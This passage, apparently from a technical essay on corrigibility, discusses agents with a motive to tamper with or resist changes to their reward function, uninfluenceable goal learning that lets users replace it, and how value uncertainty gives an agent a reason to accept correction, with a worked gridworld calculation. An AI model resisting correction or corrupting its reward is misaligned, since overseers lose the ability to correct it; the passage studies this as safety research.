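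Making the agent TI-ignoring removes that motive but leaves the agent open to corruption by anyone who can reach the reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process, so it can plan for corrections, while ignoring the possibility that people will change the process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function, and the agent has no motive to stop them. Engineers still have to secure the channel used to make such changes.

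An agent may also accept correction if it is unsure of its own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. This gives the direct learner in the gridworld a reason to visit the user, but the reason is weaker the more certain the agent is. If p is the agent's probability that the user wants rocks, it expects to gain 3(1 − p) more per step by asking first than by gathering rocks straight away, which is 1.2 when p is 60 per cent. An agent that was wrongly 99 per cent sure would expect to gain only 0.03 per step, and would need about 130 steps to make up for a two-step detour.
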